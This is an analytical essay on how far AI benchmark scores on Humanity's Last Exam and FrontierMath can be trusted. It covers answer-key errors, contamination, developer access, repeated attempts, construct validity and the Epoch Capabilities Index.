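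More than 668 of HLE's answers are right, because many of the 1,143 revisions fix only the written solution, which isn't used in scoring. Questions marked "uncertain" may also be good. The team repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and marked those it couldn't verify objectively as uncertain.

Some of the corrections are debatable too. One concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model in which a draft model proposes the next words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question is what share of the proposals the target accepts if the same model is used for both. The original answer was "less than 1", because the draft and target steps use different routines on the chip, which round slightly differently. The team changed it to exactly 1. The chance of acceptance is the target's probability for a word divided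 by the draft's, capped at 1, and for identical models the two probabilities are equal. The new answer is right in theory, but an engineer could reasonably defend the old one because of the rounding errors.

The team then tested models on the old and new versions of the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer the team changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
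|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained between 8 and 12 points, and the order stayed the same. (Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking have identical original scores in both columns, which looks like a copying error in one of the rows.)

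The table also lets us estimate roughly how much of the exam was faulty. If the whole gain comes from the changed questions, their share of the exam is the gain on all questions divided by the gain on the changed ones. For GPT-5.2 that is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, and the figure is the same for four of the other models. So the team changed the wording or the answer of about a quarter of the text-only questions. A perfect model would have scored about 75–80% on the original key. If the organisers' own figure of 15.4% is right, the maximum would be about 85%.

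All seven models scored higher on the corrected questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. This fits the filtering explanation. Many of these questions presumably got into HLE because their answer keys were wrong rather than because they were hard.

A less flattering explanation is that the team used models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs. A question with a wrong answer key was probably more likely to get attention if the models disagreed with the key than if they made the same mistake as the question's author. When a shared mistake went uncorrected, the models kept credit for a wrong answer. Audits of this type are therefore better at finding errors that lower models' scores than errors that raise them. Experts made the final decisions in HLE-Verified, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

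### FrontierMath's errors

Epoch AI also underestimated the error rate in FrontierMath. According to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), it estimated the rate at 7% when it released the benchmark. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid.

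The corrected version came out a month later, after human review. Epoch AI had corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5, and had corrected 12 of the 50 in Tier 4 and removed 7. In total, it corrected or removed 43% of the problems in the lower tiers and 38% in Tier 4, or 42% overall. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. A problem that takes a specialist days to solve can take nearly as long to check, and few people can check it, which may explain why the mistakes survived until models could help look for them.

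One of the public problems shows how such an error lowers a model's score. Epoch AI found that the problem statement contained a mistake and that several models correctly answered the problem as printed. The answer key, however, had the answer to the problem the author had meant to ask.

The effect on a score is easy to estimate. If a share e of the problems is broken, a model never gets credit for a broken one, and its accuracy on the sound ones is p, then

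expected score = p × (1 − e)

In the old Tier 4 of FrontierMath, 19 of the 50 problems were flawed (e = 0.38). A perfect model's expected score was therefore 62%, and a model that solved 76% of the sound problems would have scored about 47%. That is close to the 48% first reported for Google's AI co-mathematician, a system for mathematical research.

The scores reported for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 35% on the old Tier 4 and 73% on the new one, don't fit the formula as well. It converts 73% on the new version to 45% on the old one, which is ten points, or about five problems, above the reported score. Both scores are second-hand. If both are right, a change in Epoch AI's rules is not an obvious cause of the gap, because its instructions, token limits and time limits are the same for both versions. Chance could explain part of the gap, since one standard error on a score of 35% from 48 problems is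 about seven points. The two runs may also have used different model settings.

The formula probably overcorrects a little, because some of the 42% must have been solvable as they stood. Epoch AI reports that by October 2025, models had collectively solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. If 43% of the problems had been impossible, only about 166 would have been solvable, and models would already have solved practically all of them. That is hard to believe, because the best models still missed about 13% of the corrected set in June 2026. The May notice's figure of "fatal errors in about a third" may be a better estimate of the share that was impossible.

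### Contamination

Contamination is a particular risk for HLE because its questions and answers are public. Phan and colleagues report that frontier models scored about the same after the organisers removed the easily searchable questions. But that check covered only answers in ordinary sources, so it offers no protection against a copy of the exam itself. Each public audit adds another copy, often with worked solutions.

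The wrong answers in the key provide a test for memorisation, because a model that had memorised the key would repeat them. In the *HLE-Verified* results, the models matched the original key on only 8–20% of the changed questions and the corrected key on 43–52%. This is decent evidence that the models of early 2026 weren't simply reproducing the public key. It isn't conclusive, because the team was more likely to notice a wrong answer in the key if the models' answers differed from it.

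Answers published online are more likely to inflate scores when models can search the web. If a model with tools gets 65% and a similar one without tools gets 48%, the extra points may come from the useful skill of finding relevant papers or simply from finding the answer key. Running the model on the private held-out questions would distinguish between the two, because their answers aren't online. The questions with incorrect answer keys would provide another check, since a model that gives the published wrong answer only when it has search has probably looked it up.

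FrontierMath's problems are mostly unpublished, so the worry there is about OpenAI.

### OpenAI's funding and access

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 with a FrontierMath score of 25%, when the previous best was 2%. On the same day, Epoch AI updated the FrontierMath paper to disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had exclusive access to most of the hardest problems and their solutions. The forum post *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* describes these events and argues that the access could have helped OpenAI even if it never trained on the problems. For example, a developer can use the problems to choose between two versions of a model, or to decide what kind of mathematics to include in the training data.

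Epoch AI responded by keeping some problems from OpenAI. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a critic complained that the results on those problems didn't seem to be public. A small set of results appeared in October 2025. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over its two runs, and that five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

| Tier 4 problems | Number | Solved by GPT-5 Pro | Share |
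|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had access | 28 | 3 | 11% |
| Held out | 20 | 5 | 25% |

If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, we would expect the opposite pattern. But the sample is small. If eight solved problems were distributed at random among the 48, five or more would be in the held-out group about 18% of the time. So the result is evidence against a large advantage from access, but it could easily miss a small one.

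Comparing the two groups of problems also can't rule out an advantage that applies to both. If OpenAI studied the 28 problems and then trained its models on similar mathematics, the models would improve on the held-out 20 as well. That would be unfair to competitors, but the models would still have become better at this type of problem, which is what the score is supposed to measure.

Companies without access have done just as well, which is the best reason not to worry too much. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved one fewer problem than GPT-5 Pro, a difference Epoch AI calls statistically insignificant. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led on the corrected Tier 4.

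### OpenAI's o3 score and Epoch AI's

The 25% for o3 was OpenAI's own figure. When Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025, it got about 10%.

One reason Epoch AI suggested for the difference is that OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later 290, but that can't explain all of it. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the later set kept those problems, the same performance would give 45 out of 290, or 15.5%, even if o3 failed every new problem. The rest of the difference has to come from the harness, the computing time, luck, or a difference between the model OpenAI tested in December and the one it released.

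OpenAI's 25% was a developer's best effort on its own model, while the previous record of 2% came from someone else's standard test of other models. None of this means that OpenAI invented the 25%, but Epoch AI's 10% is the fairer number to compare with the 2%, and it is still a large improvement.

### Computing time, tools and repeated attempts

Changing the test conditions can shift a model's score by as much as the gap between two generations of models. Epoch AI measured several of these effects on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 in October 2025.

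A bigger token budget made little difference to GPT-5's score, which was 25% with a limit of 100,000 tokens and 29% with a limit of 1 million. GPT-5 reached the lower limit on only 3% of the problems, so the bigger budget can explain at most three of the four extra percentage points.

Repeated attempts changed the scores much more. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times and counted a problem as solved if any run got it right. The score rose from 29% for one run to 35% for two, 39% for four, 43% for eight, 45% for sixteen and 46% for all 32. The score of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web, rose from 27% to 49% with sixteen runs. It also solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, and Epoch AI thinks web search is the likely reason.

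Epoch AI concluded from these curves that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time. It gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them. In hindsight, wrong answer keys are a good explanation. If a third of the 290 problems had fatal errors, about 97 of the 125 unsolved ones could have been impossible to get right. The curves may have flattened mainly because the models were running out of sound problems.

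Extra attempts don't help a model that is only guessing at FrontierMath's long answers, but they do help on HLE, where about 24% of the questions are multiple-choice. A model that guesses at random on a question with five options has an 83% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. Guessing eight times would therefore "solve" around 20% of the exam, so a pass@8 score on HLE would mean very little.

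Technical failures also lower scores. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 problems, and it generally marked these as wrong. Grok 4's score of 2% represents one correct answer, so those eight problems could have raised it substantially. Gemini 3 Pro lost three Tier 4 problems the same way, which could have added up to six points to its 19%. Epoch AI published these counts, but companies that test their own models don't always do so.

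### Which comparisons over time hold up

The rise in HLE scores since launch is partly an effect of the filter, so o1's launch score of about 8% is too low a starting point. It is safer to compare later models that were not part of the filter. Grok 4 scored about 25% in July 2025 and Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 48.4% in February 2026, both without tools and on the same 2,500 questions. Wrong answer keys lowered both scores. In the *HLE-Verified* table, correcting the keys raised every score by about nine points but only narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 20.5 points to 19.2. A gain of 23 points should therefore easily hold up after correction, though a lead of two or three points may not.

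On the old version of FrontierMath, the best Tier 4 score rose from 13% in October 2025 to 38% in early 2026, or from six problems to about 18 on nearly the same set. Epoch AI regraded one problem and corrected another in January 2026, but each is worth only about two percentage points, so these changes explain at most about four of the 25 points gained.

Comparing scores from the old and new versions requires the formula. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on the old Tier 4 corresponds to about 61% on the new one. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new version, so roughly 23 of the 50 points between the two published scores come from the corrections and 27 from a better model.

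Models may have made hardly any progress on Tiers 1–3 over those months. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old version, which would be 87% on the new one if every corrected problem had been impossible before, or 75% if only a third had been. The best models scored about 87% in June, so on these assumptions, correcting the test accounts for between two-thirds and all of the rise from 50%.

The long-run comparison is much more robust. Models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath in November 2024. Even if 43% of the problems were impossible, models solved less than 4% of the rest. Nineteen months later, the best models solved about 87%.

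## Does a correct answer show the ability being tested?

Even an accurate score of 87% on FrontierMath doesn't show that a model has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. The checker accepts a correct twelve-digit number whether the model derived it, found it in an old paper or guessed a formula that happens to hold.

### Construct validity and its parts

Psychologists have a similar difficulty with personality tests, since they can't observe a personality directly and compare it with the score. They use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply the idea to AI benchmarks and define it as how strongly a score supports a claim about the thing being measured. On this definition, validity depends on the claim as well as the test. The same HLE score could be good evidence that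 a model can answer hard academic questions but poor evidence that it could do a scientist's job.

Face validity, one part of construct validity, is whether a test appears at first sight to measure what it should. HLE has plenty of it because professors wrote many of the questions and most readers can't understand them.

Content validity is whether the questions cover all the important aspects of the ability. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes HLE as a "closed-ended academic benchmark with broad subject coverage". Its content fits that description fairly well, although it leans heavily towards mathematics. The filter is a bigger problem, because it removed any question that 2024 models could answer, however central to its field. HLE's content is also much too narrow to support a claim about general intelligence, since it has no proofs, no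 experiments and hardly anything from outside academia.

A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with scores on other tests of similar abilities. Much of HLE is mathematics, so a model that does well on FrontierMath should also do well on HLE. This has held over two years, as models have improved enormously on both. The scores agree less closely among the top models. For example, GPT-6 Astra saturated Tier 4 of FrontierMath but trailed three Claude models on HLE.

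Discriminant validity is the opposite requirement, that scores on a test shouldn't correlate too strongly with scores on tests of different abilities. HLE's subject scores meet this requirement poorly. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested 29 models on 428 multiple-choice questions and found that the subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of right and wrong answers. In simulated data with no subject-specific abilities, the figure averaged 3.1%. A model's chemistry score therefore adds little information about its chemistry ability beyond what its total score provides. The sample was too small to rule out minor differences between subjects.

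Finally, predictive validity is how well a score predicts performance outside the test. Establishing it requires evidence from real work and research, which inspecting the questions can't provide.

### What the review of 445 benchmarks found

Few benchmark makers check all this. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers picked the final 445. HLE was published too late to be included.

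The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers claimed. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or margins of error to compare models. About 53% of the papers gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

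That 53% may be too high, because Bean and colleagues counted papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The categories were also open to interpretation. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the review to support a harsher verdict, that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack validity or evidence for it. The review doesn't show this. Readers have less reason to trust a test if its paper never explains why it is valid, but the test may still measure what it should.

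Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- define the ability being measured;
- measure that ability and nothing else;
- choose a representative set of tasks;
- acknowledge the limits of reused data;
- prepare for contamination;
- compare models with proper statistics;
- study the errors that models make;
- justify the claim to validity.

HLE does well on several of these criteria. Its questions were new, the organisers kept some of them private, and Scale AI publishes margins of error. It does worst on the choice of tasks, because questions selected because particular models failed them can't represent any wider set of tasks.

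The review's worked example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid measure of how well models answer such problems, and doubt only the broader claim that the results show "logical reasoning". A similar judgment seems right for FrontierMath.

### The bar exam argument

In a University of Sydney article, Riemer and Peter use the example of the bar exam to argue that a model's exam score doesn't support the wider conclusions that a person's score would.

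The reasoning in the bar exam example is roughly that human memory is too limited for anyone to memorise enough law to pass without also learning to follow a legal argument. The years of study that supply the knowledge also develop judgment, so an examiner can test the knowledge, which is easy to mark, and infer the judgment. A language model has read far more law than any student, and its training may have given it the knowledge without the judgment. The two might still go together in a model, but that isn't guaranteed.

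Mathematicians have seen signs of such a split. *Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025) quotes one who studied the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini and suggested that AI would find it harder to solve an olympiad problem for eighth-graders that needs a new idea than to count the points on "some hyperelliptic curve over a large finite field". Hardly any human would find the curve problem easier. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that Google's model solved five research-level problems from Tier 4 but gave a wrong answer to a grade-school word problem. That was a single example, and both models date from 2025. Still, we would assume that a person who had solved five Tier 4 problems could do grade-school arithmetic.

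The best reply is that only what a system can do matters, not how it does it. Riemer and Peter compare people who see intelligence in a high score to someone who thinks a calculator "understands" mathematics because it is fast. But the calculator supports this reply equally well, because accountants rely on it every day even though it understands nothing.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) offers a way to make this reply more precise. A nomological network is a theory of how an ability relates to other abilities and to test results. For example, if a model can reason, it should also do well on certain other tasks. Researchers can test the bar exam argument by checking whether it does, without settling whether something called "reasoning" exists inside the model.

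The method matters even when the answer is correct. We trust a calculator with sums nobody has checked because we know how it works. With a model, we have to predict how it will do on problems unlike those in the test, and it helps a great deal to know whether it got its answers by a method that would also work on those problems.

### Guessing a formula

FrontierMath's answers are too long to guess blindly. Their length is much less effective against a model that guesses a formula, because the model can compute a twelve-digit number from a formula just as easily without proving it.

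Epoch AI saw Deep Think do this on a variant of a public sample problem. The problem is about a procedure for sorting lists of numbers, and solving it requires knowing or deriving a formula from a 2020 paper. Sometimes Deep Think recalled the formula correctly, though in the example Epoch AI gives, it credited the wrong paper. At other times it tried to derive the formula, and succeeded only by calculating the answer for small cases, spotting the pattern and extrapolating. Mathematicians do this too, but they know that a pattern can break at the next case, and they usually go on to look for a proof. Epoch AI says that the actual FrontierMath problems are designed to resist this strategy, but that models can be quite adept at it.

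A model can also reach the right answer with a wrong argument. Epoch AI gave Deep Think a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which a snail called Turbo has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, no column contains more than one, and hitting a monster sends Turbo back to the start. The question is how many attempts he needs to be sure of getting across. The correct answer is 3, although going straight down each column in turn would take up to 2,023 attempts.

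Deep Think gave the correct answer, 3, in four of its ten tries. Each time, it sent Turbo down two adjacent columns and claimed that a third attempt must succeed, without describing that attempt. The plan fails for some arrangements of the monsters. The answer was online before Google trained the model, so Deep Think may have partly memorized it. The olympiad's graders would reject all four solutions, but checking only the final number would have given Deep Think a score of 40% on this problem.

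### Was finding the 2011 preprint a research skill?

In early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggests that it found another kind of shortcut, a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know the preprint existed.

Epoch AI's rules allow web search, so this wasn't cheating. The model still had to identify an obscure paper as relevant and apply its result correctly. Researchers spend a lot of their time doing this, and a doctoral student who found the same paper would get credit for it.

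Models haven't always been good at searching the literature. When the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili tried Deep Think on eight problems from his own research, in six of them it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the claimed result. He found GPT-5 Pro's references substantially better. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* reports that mathematicians thought Grok 4 might be the best model then available for literature search. By June 2026, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, mathematicians who graded AI proofs at Harvard found the models particularly good at finding obscure references.

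Finding the preprint was a research skill, but probably not the one the author meant to test. The author presumably judged the problem's difficulty assuming that a solver would have to do the work already done in the preprint. The solution is good evidence that GPT-5.4 Pro can find and use an existing result, but much weaker evidence that it could have solved the problem without one.

In its Deep Think report, Epoch AI calls background knowledge and creativity "somewhat fungible". The more of the literature a solver knows, the less it has to invent. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* adds that models know far more than even the most erudite mathematician, and that FrontierMath was designed mainly to test reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge.

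In the Deep Think report, Epoch AI also compared the model's results on Tiers 1–3 with ratings from the people who wrote the problems. They had rated each problem from 1 to 5 for how much background knowledge, precision and creativity it required. A negative correlation means that the model did worse on problems with higher ratings.

| What the problem demands | Correlation with Deep Think's success |
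|---|---|
| Background knowledge | −0.22 |
| Precision | −0.24 |
| Creativity | −0.09 |

All three correlations are weak. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in results that each rating accounts for, which is about 5% for background, 6% for precision and less than 1% for creativity. Mathematicians described Deep Think as lacking originality, so if the problems required creativity, it should have done much worse on those rated most creative, but it did only slightly worse. Perhaps it could substitute knowledge for creativity, or perhaps problem writers are bad at rating their own problems' creativity. Epoch AI concluded that Deep Think's progress on FrontierMath came mostly from greater mathematical knowledge and more precise computation.

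### What mathematicians saw in o3-mini's reasoning

The most direct way to find out how a model got its answers is to have experts read its reasoning. In June 2025, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI asked 14 mathematicians to study 29 reasoning traces, the text that a model writes while it works on a problem. The traces came from attempts at FrontierMath problems by o3-mini-high, OpenAI's o3-mini on its high-effort setting. The model is long out of date, so the study is weak evidence of what models can do now, but it remains a useful record of how a model could earn points on this benchmark.

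Thirteen of the 29 traces ended in a correct answer. Ho and colleagues use "cheesing" to mean getting an answer without going through all the intended reasoning. In one case, the model came up with a correct conjecture and used it to solve the problem without trying to prove it. The mathematicians found cheesing in a substantial minority of the correct solutions but none in more than half, so it affected at most six of the 13. If six hadn't counted, the model's score on this sample would have dropped from 45% to 24%.

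The mathematicians also rejected the idea that the model was only remembering. Some problem writers had deliberately disguised which techniques their problems required, and the model was still fairly good at finding the right theorems. The mathematicians gave it at least 3 out of 5 for this on about two-thirds of the traces. They were less impressed by its care, since about three-quarters of the traces contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms or formulas. One mathematician compared it to a keen graduate student who has read widely and can name-drop many results but can't extend them.

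Scoring only the final answer can also make a model look worse than it is. On one problem, o3-mini-high did almost everything right and failed only because it didn't add up a series of results at the end. The problem's author was "so impressed", but the solution scored zero. About 18% of the wrong solutions were very close to correct. In a sample of 16, that is about three, fewer than the number that may have involved cheesing, so the near misses offset only some of those cases.

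A weakness of the sample is that OpenAI ran the tests and supplied the traces, and Epoch AI didn't have all of them. A written trace also doesn't necessarily show how the model reached its answer, a problem that Ho and colleagues mention but don't investigate.

### Later checks of right answers and right reasoning

Other researchers from the same period found a much larger gap between correct answers and correct reasoning. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) graded models on mathematical inequalities, first on the final answer alone and then on the steps as well. Grok 3 mini's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 6.0%, and o1's from 62.5% to 8.0%. A model can often find the right bound in such problems by trying some numbers, but a proof has to cover every case.

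FrontierMath lets models run code, which may widen the gap between answering correctly and reasoning well. *From Proof to Program* (2025) compared seven models with and without a code tool. With the tool, they got more final answers right but showed weaker mathematical reasoning on average. Part of that result depends on automatic scoring of the reasoning steps, which is unreliable for long solutions, according to the paper.

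The gap seems to have narrowed since. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites one earlier study that found a gap of about 16 percentage points and another that found the gap grew with model size. In the paper's own results, the best and largest models have the smallest gaps.

For HLE, the best evidence comes from *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, in which Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained an error in the reasoning. Counting only correct answers with sound reasoning would lower the models' combined score from 65% to 55%.

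Ten points is a real difference, but much smaller than the drop on the inequality problems. The count is also strict, because one false statement anywhere in a solution counted against it, and a good physicist can make a slip that doesn't affect the result. But Yeadon and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses are easiest, so the share of right answers with faulty reasoning could be higher on the whole exam.

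### How much of HLE is obscure knowledge?

Even sound reasoning is weak evidence of reasoning ability if the question requires little of it. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 144 text-only physics questions with exact answers by hand and removed those that didn't require several steps of physical reasoning. Some asked only for a fact, such as the exponents in a little-known theory. That left 99 questions, so nearly a third of those they reviewed mostly tested knowledge. I expect physics to depend more on reasoning than most of HLE's other subjects apart from mathematics, so the share is probably higher in biology or the humanities.

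Some of HLE's questions require no obscure knowledge. *A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, from the newsletter of the research group EvalEval, quotes one that asks for the largest sphere, in steps of 0.01 cm, that fits inside a quarter-sphere package with a diameter of 250 cm. School geometry is enough to solve it, although the critique presents it as requiring specialised skills. A sphere of radius r that touches both flat sides has its centre at a distance of r√2 from the edge where they meet. It also touches the curved side if r√2 + r = 125, which gives a radius of about 51.78 cm and a diameter of 103.55 cm. The question got into HLE because the models of 2024 failed it, not because few people could solve it.

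Many questions need both knowledge and reasoning. One asks the solver to identify the closed syllables in a passage of Biblical Hebrew, based on recent scholarship on how a particular tradition pronounced it. The solver has to know the scholarship and then apply it to each word. If a model fails, the score doesn't show whether it lacked the knowledge or misapplied it.

The EvalEval critique mostly questions whether this is worth testing at all. It describes a hypothetical job candidate who could answer most of HLE without looking anything up. This person might be a strong contender for work as a financial analyst, software engineer or physics tutor, but would have no obvious advantage as a customer service agent or a partner for writing fiction. Even in the technical jobs, they would need to communicate well and deal with vague problems, which HLE doesn't test. This is a fair description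 of what HLE contains, but a thought experiment about a person can't show whether models with high scores lack these other skills.

The critique also suggests that the prize money may have encouraged questions that are "hard for hardness' sake". It gives no evidence for this, but the rules make it plausible. Contributors could win only with questions that the models got wrong, and asking about an obscure fact is an easy way to write one. The critique praises HLE too, especially for reporting calibration error alongside accuracy and for trying to exclude questions that a quick search would answer.

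Its main proposal is to replace the single score with a profile of skills. Each HLE question comes with a solution written by its author, which researchers could use to label the skills the question requires, such as recalling a fact, making a deduction or picturing a shape. Accurate labels would make the results much easier to interpret. But *HLE-Verified* found that most of HLE's defects are in the answers and written solutions, so someone would have to correct the solutions first.

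For any test that mixes knowledge with another skill, Bean and colleagues suggest the simpler method of testing the knowledge separately and adjusting the scores. For HLE's Hebrew question, researchers could ask a model for the pronunciation rules before showing it the passage, or give it the rules and see whether it can find the syllables. A model that still fails when given the rules has a problem with reasoning. This wouldn't work for the hummingbird question, because telling the model how many tendons there are would give it the answer.

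## Do scores across benchmarks reflect one general ability?

A model that does well on FrontierMath usually also does well on tests that have little to do with mathematics. Epoch AI checked this by ranking models on each of its main benchmarks and comparing the rankings in pairs. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median across all pairs was 0.73. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, this means that when one of two randomly chosen models scores higher on one benchmark, it also scores higher on another about three-quarters of the time.

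Subject matter made surprisingly little difference. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. (Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, with the same overall correlation.)

Similarly, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that this was due to a general factor, a single underlying quantity that statistically accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. If AI models have one too, that supports the third step of the argument from scores to AGI, that the ability behind a high score is general.

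Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single number per model, estimated from 39 benchmarks, reproduced the models' actual scores very well.

### How item response theory works

Exam designers use item response theory to compare people who answered different questions. It gives the chance that a test-taker gets a question right as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

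Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The slope a is how sharply the question separates test-takers whose ability is just above its difficulty from those just below. None of these values can be observed directly, so a program estimates them by finding the ones that best reproduce the whole table of right and wrong answers. A question is estimated to be hard if even models that do well on other questions tend to miss it.

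The same curve can describe a whole benchmark, with the expected score in place of the chance of a right answer. With a = 1, it gives:

| Ability minus difficulty (θ − b) | Expected score |
|---|---|
| −4 | 2% |
| −2 | 12% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +2 | 88% |
| +4 | 98% |

Suppose ability grows by two units a year. In the first year, the score rises only from 2% to 12%, and the benchmark looks out of reach. Over the next two years, the score rises to 88%, and people say the benchmark has collapsed. After that, the score rises slowly again, although ability has grown at the same rate throughout. A steeper slope makes the collapse faster. With a = 2, the rise from 12% to 88% takes two units of ability instead of four.

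FrontierMath's Tier 4 fits this description quite well. The table below converts the leading scores into ability, again with a = 1. I divided the first two scores by 0.62 to allow for faulty problems in the old version of the test, which they come from.

| Date | Model | Score, corrected for errors | θ − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 21% | −1.3 |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 61% | 0.5 |
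| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2.0 |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 3.7 |

The score gains shrink from 40 percentage points to 27 and then 10, but the corresponding gains in ability are 1.8, 1.5 and 1.7 units. The first gain took five months and the last took three, so progress may have sped up a little while the scores were levelling off. Astra's estimated ability is uncertain, though, because near the top of the scale one more wrong answer would lower it by about 0.7.

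### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so hardly any test is useful for both the models of 2023 and those of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can still compare these models by linking tests through the models they share. If an old model took tests A and B, and a new model took B and C, their results on B show how far apart they are. Other models that took both B and C show how much harder C is than B. With enough overlaps, a program can put all the models and benchmarks on one scale.

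Epoch AI fits a logistic curve like the one above to each benchmark and estimates all the parameters jointly. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. New results change the whole fit, so a model's score can shift slightly even when nobody has retested it.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
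|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Of the models released by early August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, but its interval overlaps heavily with those of GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7), Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1). The index distinguishes these models from those of a year earlier, but not reliably from one another.

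Epoch AI found that the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Reasoning models are trained to write out long working before they answer. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI had earlier found that the overall pace had nearly doubled, but it dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Either that date is imprecise or something else started the acceleration.

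If Epoch AI had chosen a curve of a different shape, the same scores could have produced a line that bends instead of a straight one. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, whose intervals also depend on modelling assumptions. Going from an IQ of 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. With a different curve, the models would mostly stay in the same order and would still show a great deal of improvement, but the rate of fourteen points a year is a weaker basis for predicting when models will reach a particular level of ability.

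Even a perfect scale would measure only what its benchmarks have in common. In *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, Briggs warns that assuming a single ability when there are several can distort conclusions, especially about growth. For example, if the older benchmarks in the index test mostly knowledge and the newer ones mostly coding, a rise in the index could partly reflect that change in what is tested.

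Epoch AI has separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model can score higher or lower in one of these fields than it does overall. A model with an ECI of 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well on the mathematics tests as we would expect from a model with an overall ECI of 160.

### What remains after the general factor

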